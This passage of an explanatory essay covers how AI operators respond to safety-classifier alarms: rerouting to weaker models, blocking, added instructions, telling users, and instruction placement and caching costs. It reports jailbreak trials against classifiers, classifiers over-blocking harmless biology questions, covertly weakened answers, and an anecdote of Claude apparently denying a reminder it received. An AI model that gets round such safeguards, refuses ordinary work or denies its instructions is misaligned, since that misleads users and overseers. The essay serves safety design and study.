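Anthropic routes in the opposite direction, from a stronger model to a weaker one. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competitor). If a classifier raises an alarm, an Opus model answers instead, and the user gets a message about the switch. The replacement was Opus 4.8 at launch. By November it was Opus 5, and Anthropic had extended the arrangement to Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

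Anthropic is worried about what Fable can do. An added instruction might make Fable hold back, but a user who got around it would have access to all of Fable's abilities, while a user who got around Opus's refusals would have access only to Opus's weaker ones. The protection therefore depends on Opus being less capable than Fable, and that gap narrows whenever Anthropic improves Opus. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 already has its own fallback, with flagged cybersecurity exchanges going to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable's did.

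In Anthropic's tests, the cybersecurity classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive tasks. The testers did not try to evade the safeguards, and Anthropic blocked flagged answers instead of passing them to Opus. The result is good evidence that the classifiers recognise undisguised attacks, but the tests did not show how much help Opus would have given after a fallback.

Anthropic considers a fallback far better than a refusal for harmless users. The rate of under 5% of sessions in the November prompt for Opus 5 comes from the June launch announcement, so it is not a new measurement for Fable 5.2. It is also an average over all subjects. In June, an outside tester, seconds0, put 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5. The classifier blocked 43 of them, including every high-school biology question and 73% of the virology questions, while Opus 4.8 answered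 all 120. The samples for each subject were small, but the classifier was probably reacting more to the subject than to the danger, since it blocked school biology more often than virology.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose to launch Fable with almost all biology queries blocked because a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests. Fable now handles most questions about lab results and symptoms. Virology, toxicology and molecular design questions still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists gained less than patients and students.

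Routing also makes a model harder for outsiders to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some test prompts and the software sent others to Opus 4.8. When prompts are rerouted, the score partly or wholly reflects Opus 4.8's performance. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

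Anthropic at first chose a different response for a fourth subject, the development of frontier AI models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable still answered, but the software deliberately made its help less effective without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and agreed to make the safeguard visible after researchers protested. A secretly weakened answer can be worse for a harmless user than a block, because the user may build on it instead of looking elsewhere.

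### Blocking with Constitutional Classifiers

The best known figures on blocking come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, and had Claude use it to generate training examples for separate input and output classifiers. They then tried 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

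The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. Computation rose by 23.7%.

People did better against the system than the synthetic prompts had. In a public trial that February, 339 participants made more than 300,000 attempts to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four got answers to all eight, one of them with a single method that worked on every question. The task was easier than it would be in practice, because the classifiers did not change during the trial and an automatic grader gave attackers quick feedback, but blocking still depends on the monitor catching the attack.

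Anthropic has since moved to the combination of probe and text classifier described earlier. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found one serious vulnerability in it and no method that drew detailed answers to every target question. Its flag rate of 0.05% is far below the earlier figure of 0.38%, but closer to the 0.073% of traffic that the older design refused when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison. Two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The reduction in computation is a clearer gain. The researchers report a fortyfold reduction relative to their own exchange classifier, which used half as much computation again as the rebuilt older system. Relative to the older system, the reduction is about 29-fold. If that system added roughly a quarter to the computation needed to run the model, the new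 one adds less than 1%.

Cost is no longer a strong argument against blocking, at least for a large company that can read its model's activations. Fable's classifiers grew out of the same line of work, but they trigger a fallback, whereas earlier classifiers triggered a refusal. An operator can use much the same monitor for either response.

### Matching the response to the risk

The choice between blocking and an added instruction comes down to a comparison of two losses. For each correct alarm, let there be *n* false ones. Let *k* be the compliance rate, *H* the harm done by one dangerous answer, and *L* what a harmless user loses by getting a block and not a cautious answer. Blocking does less damage overall when

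(1 − *k*)*H* > *nL*

The left side is the harm that gets past the added instruction, and the right side is the extra burden on harmless users. In the example of a million conversations, *n* is 9,990 / 950, or about 10.5. With a compliance rate of 90%, blocking is worthwhile only if a dangerous answer does more than about 105 times as much harm as an unnecessary block. If the operator reduces the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, *n* falls to about 1.05, and the harm ratio needed to justify blocking falls to about 10.5.

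Blocking is easier to justify for a severe harm, because severity raises *H*. Rarity counts against blocking because it raises *n*, although people often say that blocking suits harms that are both rare and severe. Blocking is tolerable for rare harms only when the forbidden category is narrow enough for the monitor to have a very low false-alarm rate.

An added instruction is most attractive when a careful answer keeps most of its value for a harmless user, so that *L* is large. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be planning a celebration or building explosives. A model can explain how professionals fire displays safely and leave out the figures, which helps fairly well with a celebration but hardly at all with explosives.

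The inequality also assumes that nothing is lost when the software blocks a user who really is dangerous. That holds for an attacker. If the person at risk is the user, the right side needs another term, *D*, for the harm of leaving that person without an answer:

(1 − *k*)*H* > *nL* + *D*

A user might write for half an hour about feeling hopeless and then ask for the maximum dose of a common painkiller. They may only have a headache, or they may be in danger. *H* could be a death, so without *D* the calculation would favour blocking. But a block might end the only conversation the user is having, at the worst moment. An added instruction can tell the model to withhold the figure, respond to the distress and offer help in finding support. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 already contains a similar rule for questions about medications after signs of distress, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse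 the harmful details while continuing the conversation. An alarm can reinforce such a rule when the warning signs are many messages back.

The operator should not rely on the instruction alone, because the model may not follow it. A notice with a helpline number appears whatever the model writes. A monitor can also check the answer, hold back any draft that contains the dose, and have the model try again. This also withholds the dose from a user who only has a headache, but that does little harm because the dose is printed on the packet.

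A request for a phishing email is harder to judge. Suppose a user wants a message that appears to come from a bank and asks the reader to log in. The user may be a security trainer, since companies test their staff with such messages. A cautious answer can explain the usual warning signs or provide a training exercise with an invented bank and no working link. Such an answer keeps much of its value for a trainer but gives a fraudster little that is ready to send. The harm from one email may well not exceed 105 times the trainer's loss, in which case an added instruction is the better response.

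The answer changes if the user names a real bank, supplies 60,000 addresses and asks for wording that gets past spam filters. *H* is larger because there would be more victims, and *n* is smaller because few harmless people ask for this combination. An operator could start by adding an instruction, then block once these details appear. In either version, routing to a weaker model would help only if that model were also more likely to refuse, because even a much weaker model can write a convincing email.

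Suppose a user asks how to make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily between people. Even with a compliance rate of 99.9%, blocking is the better choice if a dangerous answer does more than about 10,500 times the harm of an unnecessary block. An answer that helped cause an epidemic would do far more harm than that. No compliance rate that an operator could realistically establish by testing would be high enough, so the software should block.

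Most questions about pathogens are nothing like this one. A student may ask how a virus enters a cell, and a vaccine researcher may need to grow the same organism that an attacker would want. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Blocking every such question would put the whole burden on biologists and their students. An operator could block only a narrow set of requests about making or enhancing pathogens, and route ambiguous professional requests to a model that lacks the dangerous skill. For researchers who need the stronger model, Anthropic has begun to offer verified access with more permissive biology safeguards. This requires knowing who is asking as well as what the message contains.

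## Writing the added instruction and deciding what the user is told

An operator has to write the added instruction, or at least the rules for generating it, before knowing which users will trigger the classifier. The same text will be used for a person in danger and a nurse with a professional question, so it has to make the model careful but still useful.

### General reminders and specific limits

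The simplest instruction to add is a general appeal to good conduct. Xie and colleagues published the best-known example, the *self-reminder*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. Their software put the user's message between two reminders that ChatGPT should be responsible and should not generate harmful or misleading content. They used no monitor, so every message got the same reminders. In their tests, the self-reminder cut the success rate of jailbreaks from about 67% to 19%.

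Researchers now use the self-reminder mainly as a baseline for judging newer defences, as in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026). Some vary its tone. Among the versions in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), one uses "must" instead of "should" and another praises the model as already good at avoiding harmful content.

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, found that the self-reminder helped much less when models planned actions for a simulated hospital robot. They gave each of 72 language models 270 harmful instructions, and on average 54.4% of the responses violated medical ethics. The self-reminder lowered the violation rates of the least safe models only modestly, and left them too high for clinical use. The models complied more often with orders that sounded plausible, such as changing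 the settings of a life-support machine, than with openly destructive ones. Reminding a model to be responsible does little to help if it treats a plausible-sounding harmful order as ordinary care.

A safety text might help a model tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, or it might just make the model readier to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to distinguish perception from bias. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

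*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d*′ means that the model separates the two groups better, and a lower *c* means that it refuses more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification. Each priority came in a vague form, an explicit form, and an explicit form with a default for uncertain cases. Prompts that stressed refusal gave an average *c* of 0.30, against 0.55 for prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. The prompts had much smaller and less consistent effects on *d*′, which depended mostly on the model. Clearer wording made models readier to refuse but did not reliably make them better at choosing what to refuse. (These results rest mainly on ten open models, because the three strongest models got at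 most 30 requests each.)

For a model with a *d*′ of 2.4, lowering *c* from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. If the added text is in a standing system prompt, the higher refusal rate applies to all harmless users. The text doesn't help the model tell safe requests from unsafe ones, but the monitor can distinguish between them. If the operator adds the text only after an alarm, and the monitor flags 1% of harmless conversations, the other 99% are unaffected.

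Refusal is often the wrong response, so it helps to specify what the model should withhold and what it should still provide. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) describes a test of such an instruction on Mistral 7B, a small model that turned plain-language commands into actions for industrial equipment. The instruction required the model to refuse unsafe actions, including settings outside the permitted range, but counted refusing a safe command as an error. With this instruction, the model stopped proposing actions for 23 out-of-range commands and 20 commands labelled "bypass", but began to act on three other bypass commands. It did not stop acting on any harmless command.

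The instruction had no effect on commands that relied on a claim of authority. The model could compare a setting with the equipment's permitted ranges, which were in its input, but it probably had nothing to check such a claim against. The instruction also changed the length and order of the prompt, so its safety content may not explain the whole effect.

Small changes in phrasing can also have effects that are hard to predict. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compares several ways of asking a model to meet an exact count. One instruction phrased with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points relative to a positive version, but a second "avoid" phrasing did nearly as well as the positive one. Making the positive sentence longer lowered compliance by 6.7 points, and moving the target later in the sentence lowered it by 18.2. Counting is very different from safety,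 but the results suggest that an operator should keep the instruction short, put the main requirement near the start, and test several wordings.

### Facts, commands and the model's own judgement

Anthropic advises developers to write a mid-conversation system message as context, not as a command that overrides the user. They should state what has changed and let Claude act on it. Because Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that appear to work against the user, even in system text, a line such as "ignore what the user said" is less effective than a statement of the new fact. Anthropic gives no figures for the difference, and its examples concern a shrinking token budget and a late message from the user, not a detected risk.

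The advice applies fairly well to alarms. The model can compare "The user may be in distress" with the rest of the conversation. But a fact alone doesn't specify how to respond, so a model given only that sentence could state the maximum dose of a painkiller and add a helpline number. When the potential harm is serious, the operator needs to give both the fact and the limit that follows from it.

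The operator must also decide whether the model may judge the instruction irrelevant, as Anthropic allows for its long-conversation reminder. This discretion lets the model correct a false alarm, but it also lets a manipulative user escape the restriction by persuading the model that the alarm was a mistake. In the earlier comparison with blocking, discretion reduces both the compliance rate and the loss to harmless users. Discretion makes sense where false alarms are common and one bad answer does limited harm. An operator can also set a mandatory rule for the most dangerous detail and leave the rest to the model.

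The earlier case of the user who sounds hopeless and asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller shows how these choices combine. A weak instruction might read:

> WARNING: This user is suicidal. Ignore what they ask. You must be responsible and must never produce harmful content. Deny that you have received this message.

A better one might read:

> Leave out doses and other details someone could use for self-harm, because a safety classifier detected possible signs of distress in this conversation. The classifier is often wrong. If the user's own messages suggest distress, respond to that first and offer help in finding support. Otherwise, help as usual with everything else, and suggest a pharmacist for questions about doses. You don't need to mention this note, but don't deny it if the user asks.

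The first text presents a guess as a fact. If false alarms are as common as in the earlier example, "this user is suicidal" would usually be false, and a model that relied on it might start talking about a crisis to someone with a headache. The second text describes the alarm as uncertain evidence and directs the model to the user's own messages, which are better evidence.

Claude's training makes it resist commands like "Ignore what they ask." A better instruction is narrower and includes the reason in the same sentence.

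Asking the model to be responsible leaves unclear whether a dose printed on every packet counts as harmful content. The better text names doses at the start. It also states what the model can still offer, whereas a model that follows the weak text can do little except refuse. The better text's limit on doses applies whatever the model concludes about the user, but the model may use its judgement about everything else.

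Finally, the weak text orders the model to lie. The better one lets it keep quiet about the note unless the user asks.

Both texts are invented. The second is about three times as long as the first, and the added length may reduce compliance. An operator would have to test whether the second text's advantages outweigh that effect.

### A fixed text or a new one for each conversation

The better text above would suit any conversation in which the monitor detects distress. An operator could instead have a language model write a new instruction each time. In *SaplingGuard*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a system for teenagers and compared it with a version that used fixed texts.

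Before the assistant answers, SaplingGuard runs three steps, which the researchers call agents. All three use the open model Qwen3-32B.

1. The profile agent keeps a record of the user, including age, school results, family situation, personality and current mood. It replaces a lasting trait only when it has stronger evidence for a new value, but updates the mood and topic at every turn.
2. The risk agent searches 36 rules, each with a description of a risk and a policy for handling it. It scores every rule as 0.65 × its match with the latest message + 0.35 × its match with the profile, and takes up to five rules that score at least 0.5. It adds any rules that applied earlier in the conversation, then reads the whole conversation to decide which ones apply now.
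3. If a rule applies, the optimisation agent rewrites the user's message and writes one to three sentences of guidance for the assistant. It might turn a question about skipping meals to lose weight quickly into one about eating well. If no rule applies, the message goes through unchanged.

The researchers wrote 276 test conversations of three turns each. The first turn is innocent, the second introduces a harmful idea, such as the claim that girls are naturally more delicate, and the third asks the assistant to endorse the idea or advise on it. They ran the conversations on nine assistants, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten invented teenage profiles. GPT-5.6 scored each answer from −2, for actively helping with something harmful, to +2, for rejecting the harmful idea and giving constructive guidance. Human annotators agreed with its scores on 98.8% of a sample.

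SaplingGuard cut the share of answers with a negative score, which the researchers count as harmful, from 17.1% to 5.3%, and raised the average score from 0.70 to 1.00. The benefit grew as the conversations went on. The harmful share fell from 9.7% to 6.2% in the first turn and from 23.2% to 5.2% in the third. The risk agent's search also returned a rule of the right kind more often with the profile (63.7% of the time) than with only the latest message (50.8%).

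Tan and colleagues tested which parts mattered by removing them one at a time, with Llama 3.1 70B as the assistant. One version replaced the rewriting and the generated guidance with a fixed template that put the text of the matching policies before the user's original message. Without any protection, about 18.4% of this assistant's answers were harmful.

| Version | Harmful answers | Conversations with a harmful answer | Answers scored +2 | Average score |
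| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 5.3% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 1.02 |
| Fixed policy text | 4.5% | 10.8% | 13.0% | 0.90 |
| No profile | 6.6% | 15.9% | 20.7% | 0.96 |
| No separate risk assessment | 9.4% | 22.1% | 15.6% | 0.86 |

The fixed text prevented slightly more harm than the generated text, but the answers were less constructive. In one run of 828 answers, that means about seven fewer harmful answers and about 72 fewer with the top score. The comparison does not show whether the rewritten question or the added guidance produced the better answers, since the full system used both. Deciding which rules actually applied made a larger difference than either, which supports working on the monitor before the wording of the added text.

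The test favours SaplingGuard in one respect, because the rules cover the same seven kinds of risk as the conversations. It also has no set of wholly harmless conversations, so it doesn't measure how often the system rewrites a teenager's innocent question. Tan and colleagues leave that trade-off to future work.

For most operators, a fixed text for each kind of risk seems like the better starting point, because specialists can review it and the operator can measure its effects in advance. A generated text differs each time and may repeat the user's own words. If the software puts it in a system message, those words gain the operator's authority, which is why Anthropic warns developers against placing outside text there. A template can provide some of the benefits of generated text if the software fills in details, such as the kind of risk and the user's age group, from a closed list of options.

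### Training a model to follow switchable policies

Most models have only general training in following system text, so their other learned habits can interfere with a safety instruction. In *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a method they call PACT to train a model specifically to change its safety behaviour when the policy in its prompt changes.

PACT has two layers of policy. A *global policy*, trained into the model's weights, covers the most serious risks, such as child abuse and biological weapons. The operator can add a configurable policy in the prompt that assigns each other kind of risk one of three actions: comply, guide the user towards something constructive, or reject the request. The model first checks a request against the global policy. If it finds a match, it guides the user or rejects the request, and skips the configurable policy. Otherwise,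 it classifies the request under the operator's policy, writes down the action and answers accordingly.

For training, the researchers had the base model, Qwen3-8B, classify risky requests under many policies and write a complying, a guiding and a rejecting answer to each request. They could then pair one request with several policies and train the model on the answer each policy required. They also included examples in which the configurable policy permitted something that the global policy forbids, and the correct response was a rejection.

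The researchers tested the model on 5,361 requests covering five kinds of risk absent from the training data, and assigned "comply" or "guide" to each request at random. The score, which has a maximum of 1, rewards helpful answers that respect the policy and penalises helpful answers that break it. PACT averaged 0.56, and the best of the four comparison models averaged 0.43. When they removed the written classification and choice of action, PACT's score dropped to 0.23.

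PACT's lead came from requests it was supposed to answer. It scored 0.89 where the policy called for compliance, against 0.54 for the next best model. But where guidance was called for, it scored 0.23, below the 0.31 of two open models from OpenAI. An instruction added after an alarm is normally meant to make the model more careful, so these results are less encouraging for monitor-triggered instructions than PACT's average score is.

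The global policy was also less firm than the term "non-overridable" implies. Among requests that triggered it, 99% of answers were safe on the researchers' own test but only 83% on a public one. The tests used separate requests with the policy already in place, so an operator who wanted an alarm to switch one kind of risk from "comply" to "guide" halfway through a conversation would have to test that.

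### Telling the user

An operator can tell users in general terms that a monitor exists, tell a particular user that an alarm affected an answer, or show that user the added instruction. The Decoder reported that OpenAI did not notify ChatGPT users when its safety router changed the model, and that they could find out only by asking. Some critics found this patronising. Anthropic tells users when it switches them from Claude Fable to Opus 5. If the switch confuses a user, Opus 5 can quote a short explanation from its system prompt or answer in its own words.

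Telling users that a safety check may have shortened an answer is more honest, because otherwise they may mistake a deliberate omission for the limit of what the assistant can say. It also helps correct errors. A nurse who learns that an alarm made the answer more cautious can explain the context, report the mistake or look the figure up elsewhere. If the nurse never finds out, the operator won't receive the complaint that would have revealed a false alarm.

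The case for silence is strongest when the user is looking for a way around the monitor. Anthropic makes this argument in the child safety rules of its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). When Claude declines a request under these rules, it should state the principle but not the cues it noticed or where the line lies, because "narrating the boundary teaches how to reframe around it". The rule applies to Claude's reasoning as well as its reply.

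Silence can also protect vulnerable users, because a notice that software has classified them as suicidal could frighten or embarrass them. The Opus 5 prompt takes a middle course for mental health. Anthropic wants Claude to raise its concerns openly and kindly without reviewing what was said earlier, so a user can learn that the assistant is worried without hearing about classifiers.

The arguments for and against telling the user mostly concern different information. A harmless user needs to know that a restriction applied and how to challenge it, while an abuser gains most from knowing the exact cues and the threshold. A short notice such as "An automatic safety check may have made this answer more cautious", with a link for reporting mistakes, gives the harmless user what they need and reveals little to the abuser. An abuser can use the notice to learn whether each attempt triggered the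 check, but a visible refusal already reveals nearly as much. The operator may still prefer to omit the notice for the most dangerous subjects.

Not telling users about an added instruction is harder to defend if the model also denies that the instruction exists. In May 2026 a user described an informal experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 that may have shown such a denial. The user wrote "How are you?" backwards, and Claude mentioned in its visible reasoning that an ethics reminder seemed to have been triggered, although the message was harmless. When the user asked about the reminder, Claude said there wasn't one. After the user showed it a screenshot of its reasoning, Claude began to describe its instructions but suggested that it might have imagined the reminder. In a later session, Claude referred in its reasoning to a rule that users should not learn about the reminder, and the chat ended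 soon after the user pointed this out.

The experimenter had only one account and no controlled replication. They warned that Claude may have been *confabulating*, or inventing a consistent but false story about how it works. A planned check with a made-up "reversed text reminder" failed because the app had started switching such requests to an older model.

Claude could have produced the name without receiving a reminder, because Anthropic's standing prompts list an ethics reminder by name. In *evolution of claude system prompts*, jsynowiec counts the section on reminders among the stable parts of those prompts, in a comparison that includes Opus 4.7. The mention is therefore weak evidence that a classifier had reacted to the backwards greeting. The denial is also wrong as a general statement, since Anthropic discloses that such reminders exist.

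The denial may not have been a deliberate lie, though. If the software attached a reminder to one message and removed it before the next, the model had no record of it when the user asked. An operator who removes instructions like this should not let the model state confidently which instructions it received earlier. SaplingGuard creates a similar problem. Its optimisation agent is instructed not to mention its rewriting, and the assistant receives only the rewritten message. If a teenager asks why the answer does not match the question, the assistant cannot explain, because it never received the original.

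Claude can be more open about its unpublished instructions, as in the earlier exchange between Willison and Fable 5.1.

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the warning goes to the user and the model's instructions stay the same. They built a browser extension that has a second language model check each answer from ChatGPT or Claude for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. A small label under the answer shows the number of problems or "No issues detected", and users can click it for an explanation. The extension recorded the chats of 45 frequent users for a week without showing warnings, then displayed them in the second week.

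Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed much less. They questioned, checked or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of flagged answers when the warnings were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, and the change across participants was not statistically significant. They reported looking for other viewpoints less often in the second week, when the average fell from 3.64 to 2.93 on a five-point scale. Everyone had the weeks in the same order, so different tasks may explain part of the drop, but some participants described the extension as a safety net that did the checking for them.

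The extension also showed warnings very often, flagging 44% of answers in the second week. Participants found 67% of the warnings they rated helpful. The share was about 80% for warnings about overconfidence and about relying on the chatbot for health or legal advice, but 42% for warnings that the chatbot was presenting itself as human. Participants earned a bonus for rating warnings, so ordinary users would probably give them less attention. All these warnings were about the chatbot's answers, and people may react quite differently to a warning about themselves.

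Some participants took "No issues detected" as confirmation that an answer was correct. One wrote that it "makes me trust the information more". In an earlier validation, however, the checker agreed with a human annotator only 75% of the time on whether a conversation had any problem. An operator should therefore not display an all-clear message. A notice that appears only after an alarm can also mislead, because regular users may come to read its absence as approval, even when the monitor has missed a problem.

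## Placing the instruction and withdrawing it

An operator's software has to insert the instruction somewhere in the model's input and, in most designs, remove it later. This table compares four placements for a 200-token instruction in a 60,000-token conversation. Costs are in *token-equivalents*, each equal to the price of one ordinary input token.

| Placement | Authority | Distance from the answer | Cost | Can a user forge it? |
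| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewritten system prompt | The operator's | The whole conversation | About 60,200 | No |
| Mid-conversation system message | The operator's, and above earlier system text | None | About 6,200 | No |
| Tagged text in the user's message | The user's, unless the model has learned to trust the tag | None | About 6,200 | Yes, by typing the tag |
| Plain text in the user's message | The user's | None | About 6,200 | Yes, by typing anything |

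Anthropic points out that Claude also follows instructions in user messages. The system label therefore matters mainly when the operator and the user want different things, as they usually do after an alarm. For example, the club secretary wants a script that evades spam filters, and the operator wants the model to withhold it.

Tagged text is still labeled as the user's, but an operator can give it more weight by explaining the tag in the system prompt, as Anthropic does for its long-conversation reminder. Pydantic's guide *System Reminders* describes a toolkit for building AI agents that follows a convention from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It wraps each reminder in a "system-reminder" tag so that the model treats it as a note from the software. A user can type the same tag, so the operator's software should remove any such tags from the user's text before adding its own.

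A forged warning that only makes the assistant more careful does little damage, but a forged message withdrawing a warning, such as "the earlier safety note no longer applies", is much more useful to an attacker. An operator who relies on tags should therefore never use tagged text to withdraw a warning.

Adding the instruction to the user's message as plain text is the weakest placement, because the model can't distinguish it from the user's own words. If a user asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller and the added text says to leave out doses, the message contains two conflicting requests, and nothing in it shows which one the user meant. The user can also cancel the instruction in the next message. However, plain text works with any chat model, and the self-reminder that Xie and colleagues tested on ChatGPT used this placement.

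The distance between an instruction and the answer matters because models can stop following early instructions in a long conversation. In *Following Instructions Quality*, a developer with a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 reports that after about 40 messages the model sometimes ignored its instructions completely. Pydantic calls this "instruction fade" and built its reminders to counter it. Neither source measures the effect, but both support placing a safety instruction close to the answer.

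### Why editing the start is expensive

When a model processes a text, it computes intermediate results for every token and uses them to process later tokens. With *prompt caching*, the company that runs the model stores these results and reuses them when the next request begins with the same text. The user waits less, and the operator pays less for the reused part.

Each token's results depend on all the tokens before it, so a model can reuse stored results from an earlier request only up to the first point where the new request differs. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the order of a request as tool definitions, then the system prompt, then the messages. Adding a sentence to the system prompt therefore forces the model to process the whole conversation again, while adding a message at the end leaves the earlier results usable.

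For many Claude models, such as Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5, a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one. Suppose all 60,000 tokens of the conversation are in the cache. (The user's latest message is new in either case, so it doesn't affect the comparison.) Then

appending: 60,000 × 0.1 + 200 = 6,200

editing the start: 60,000 + 200 = 60,200

Cached tokens have become cheaper on the newest models, which widens the gap:

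| Price of a cached token, relative to a fresh one | Models | Appending | Editing the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6,200 | 60,200 |
| 0.05 | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra | 3,200 | 60,200 |
| 0.025 | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,700 | 60,200 |

Anthropic and OpenAI both charge 1.25 times the ordinary price to store new text in the cache. With that surcharge, editing the start on Fable 5.2 costs as much as 75,250 ordinary tokens, or about 60 cents at $8 per million tokens. Appending costs as much as 1,750, or about 1.4 cents. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same $8 price for GPT-6.2 Astra, where appending would cost about 2.6 cents.

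Although sixty cents is a lot for one message, it adds little to the cost of a whole service. The earlier example of a million conversations had 10,940 alarms, including false ones. If every alarm came in a conversation of this length, editing the start would cost about $6,600 on Fable 5.2 and appending about $150. Even the larger sum is less than a cent per conversation. The delay may bother an operator more, because the user has to wait while the model processes 60,000 tokens again.

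The saving also disappears when the cache is empty. Anthropic keeps stored results for five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used them, or for an hour at a higher price. If a user takes ten minutes to reply, an operator with the default setting pays to process the whole conversation again wherever it puts the instruction. The saving is also small in a short conversation. If the club secretary's five messages and their answers came to 2,000 tokens, editing the start on Fable 5.2 would cost about two cents.

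Editing the system prompt doesn't delete the old results, so the operator can reuse them by restoring the original prompt before they expire. But three turns of an ordinary chat can easily take longer than five minutes, so an operator who edits the system prompt will often pay twice, once when the alarm begins and again when it ends.

### Anthropic's interface, step by step

Anthropic's interface rejects any request that has a mid-conversation system message in the wrong position. The message must come directly after a user message, or after an assistant turn that ends with the result of a tool that Anthropic runs. It must also be the last message in the list or come directly before an assistant message. It can't come between a tool request and its result.

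When a monitor raises an alarm on the user's fifth message, *u*₅, the software adds the instruction after that message, and Claude then answers. If the alarm is on Claude's answer, *a*₅, the software normally can't add the instruction directly after that answer. It has to wait for the user's next message, *u*₆, and add the instruction after that.

If two monitors raise alarms together, the software can add their instructions one after the other, and Claude treats them as a single block. When two system messages conflict, the later one takes precedence. For example, if the software adds a safety instruction to leave out doses at turn 5, and another part of it adds "answer medication questions in full" at turn 7, Claude should follow the later message. An operator who uses system messages for several purposes needs to check that the routine ones can't accidentally cancel the safety ones.

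A developer can make a system message expire at the next user message by setting its clear_at field to "next_user_message". The developer's software must keep sending the expired message in its original place, but Anthropic removes it before Claude processes the conversation and doesn't charge for it.

A one-turn instruction can end too early when an assistant uses tools, because Anthropic counts a tool result as a user message. Suppose the monitor detects distress in a question about a painkiller, and the software adds a one-turn instruction to leave out doses. Claude first looks up the drug in the developer's database. The database entry comes back in a user message, which ends the instruction before Claude starts its answer. The software therefore has to add the instruction again after every tool result, although Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message in that position. Tools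 that run on Anthropic's own servers don't cause this problem.

Deleting an instruction once it has served its purpose changes the conversation from the place where the instruction appeared, so the stored results for everything after it no longer match. On newer models, deletion also affects Claude's reasoning. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the interface returns this reasoning as *thinking blocks*. The developer sends these blocks back with later requests so that Claude can build on them. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the newer models tie each block to everything before it, including the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages. If any of that changes, the interface either rejects the request or drops the affected blocks, depending on a setting.

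The check applies from Fable 5.1 onwards and also covers Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It gives operators a second reason not to edit the system prompt during an alarm, because the edit would invalidate all of Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation, which might include early signs of danger that Claude had noticed.

Pydantic's toolkit uses an older design that can run into this problem. It adds each reminder to a single request and never saves it in the history, which keeps the cached part intact and stops old reminders from piling up. But Claude's reasoning for that turn comes after the reminder. When the next request omits the reminder, the text before that reasoning has changed, and the check will fail on a newer model. Anthropic's one-turn messages avoid this because the software must keep sending them, word for word, after they expire. Even updating a timestamp in an expired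 message counts as a change.

Besides adding text, a system message can withdraw a tool or change how much effort Claude puts into its reasoning, though these features are still in beta. If the club secretary's assistant had a tool for sending email, the operator could withdraw it when adding the instruction about spam. The tool would then be unavailable to the model even if it ignored the instruction. Raising the effort level would resemble OpenAI's decision to send sensitive messages to reasoning models, but without switching models. Neither change can expire after one turn, so the software has to reverse it with a later message.

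Older Claude models don't accept system messages among the turns. According to AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages*, a guide for developers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, the interface rejects a request that sends one to an unsupported model. If an operator's software adds an instruction this way and then routes the conversation to an older model, it has to move the instruction from the system message to that model's system prompt. Editing the system prompt loses no further stored results in this case, because routing gives them up anyway.

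### How OpenAI and Google handle it

OpenAI lets developers put operator instructions in two places. A *developer message* can appear anywhere among the turns and stays in the history. Text in the "instructions" field applies only to the current request. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI adds this text after the rest of the input, which puts it close to the answer and after the part that the cache can reuse.

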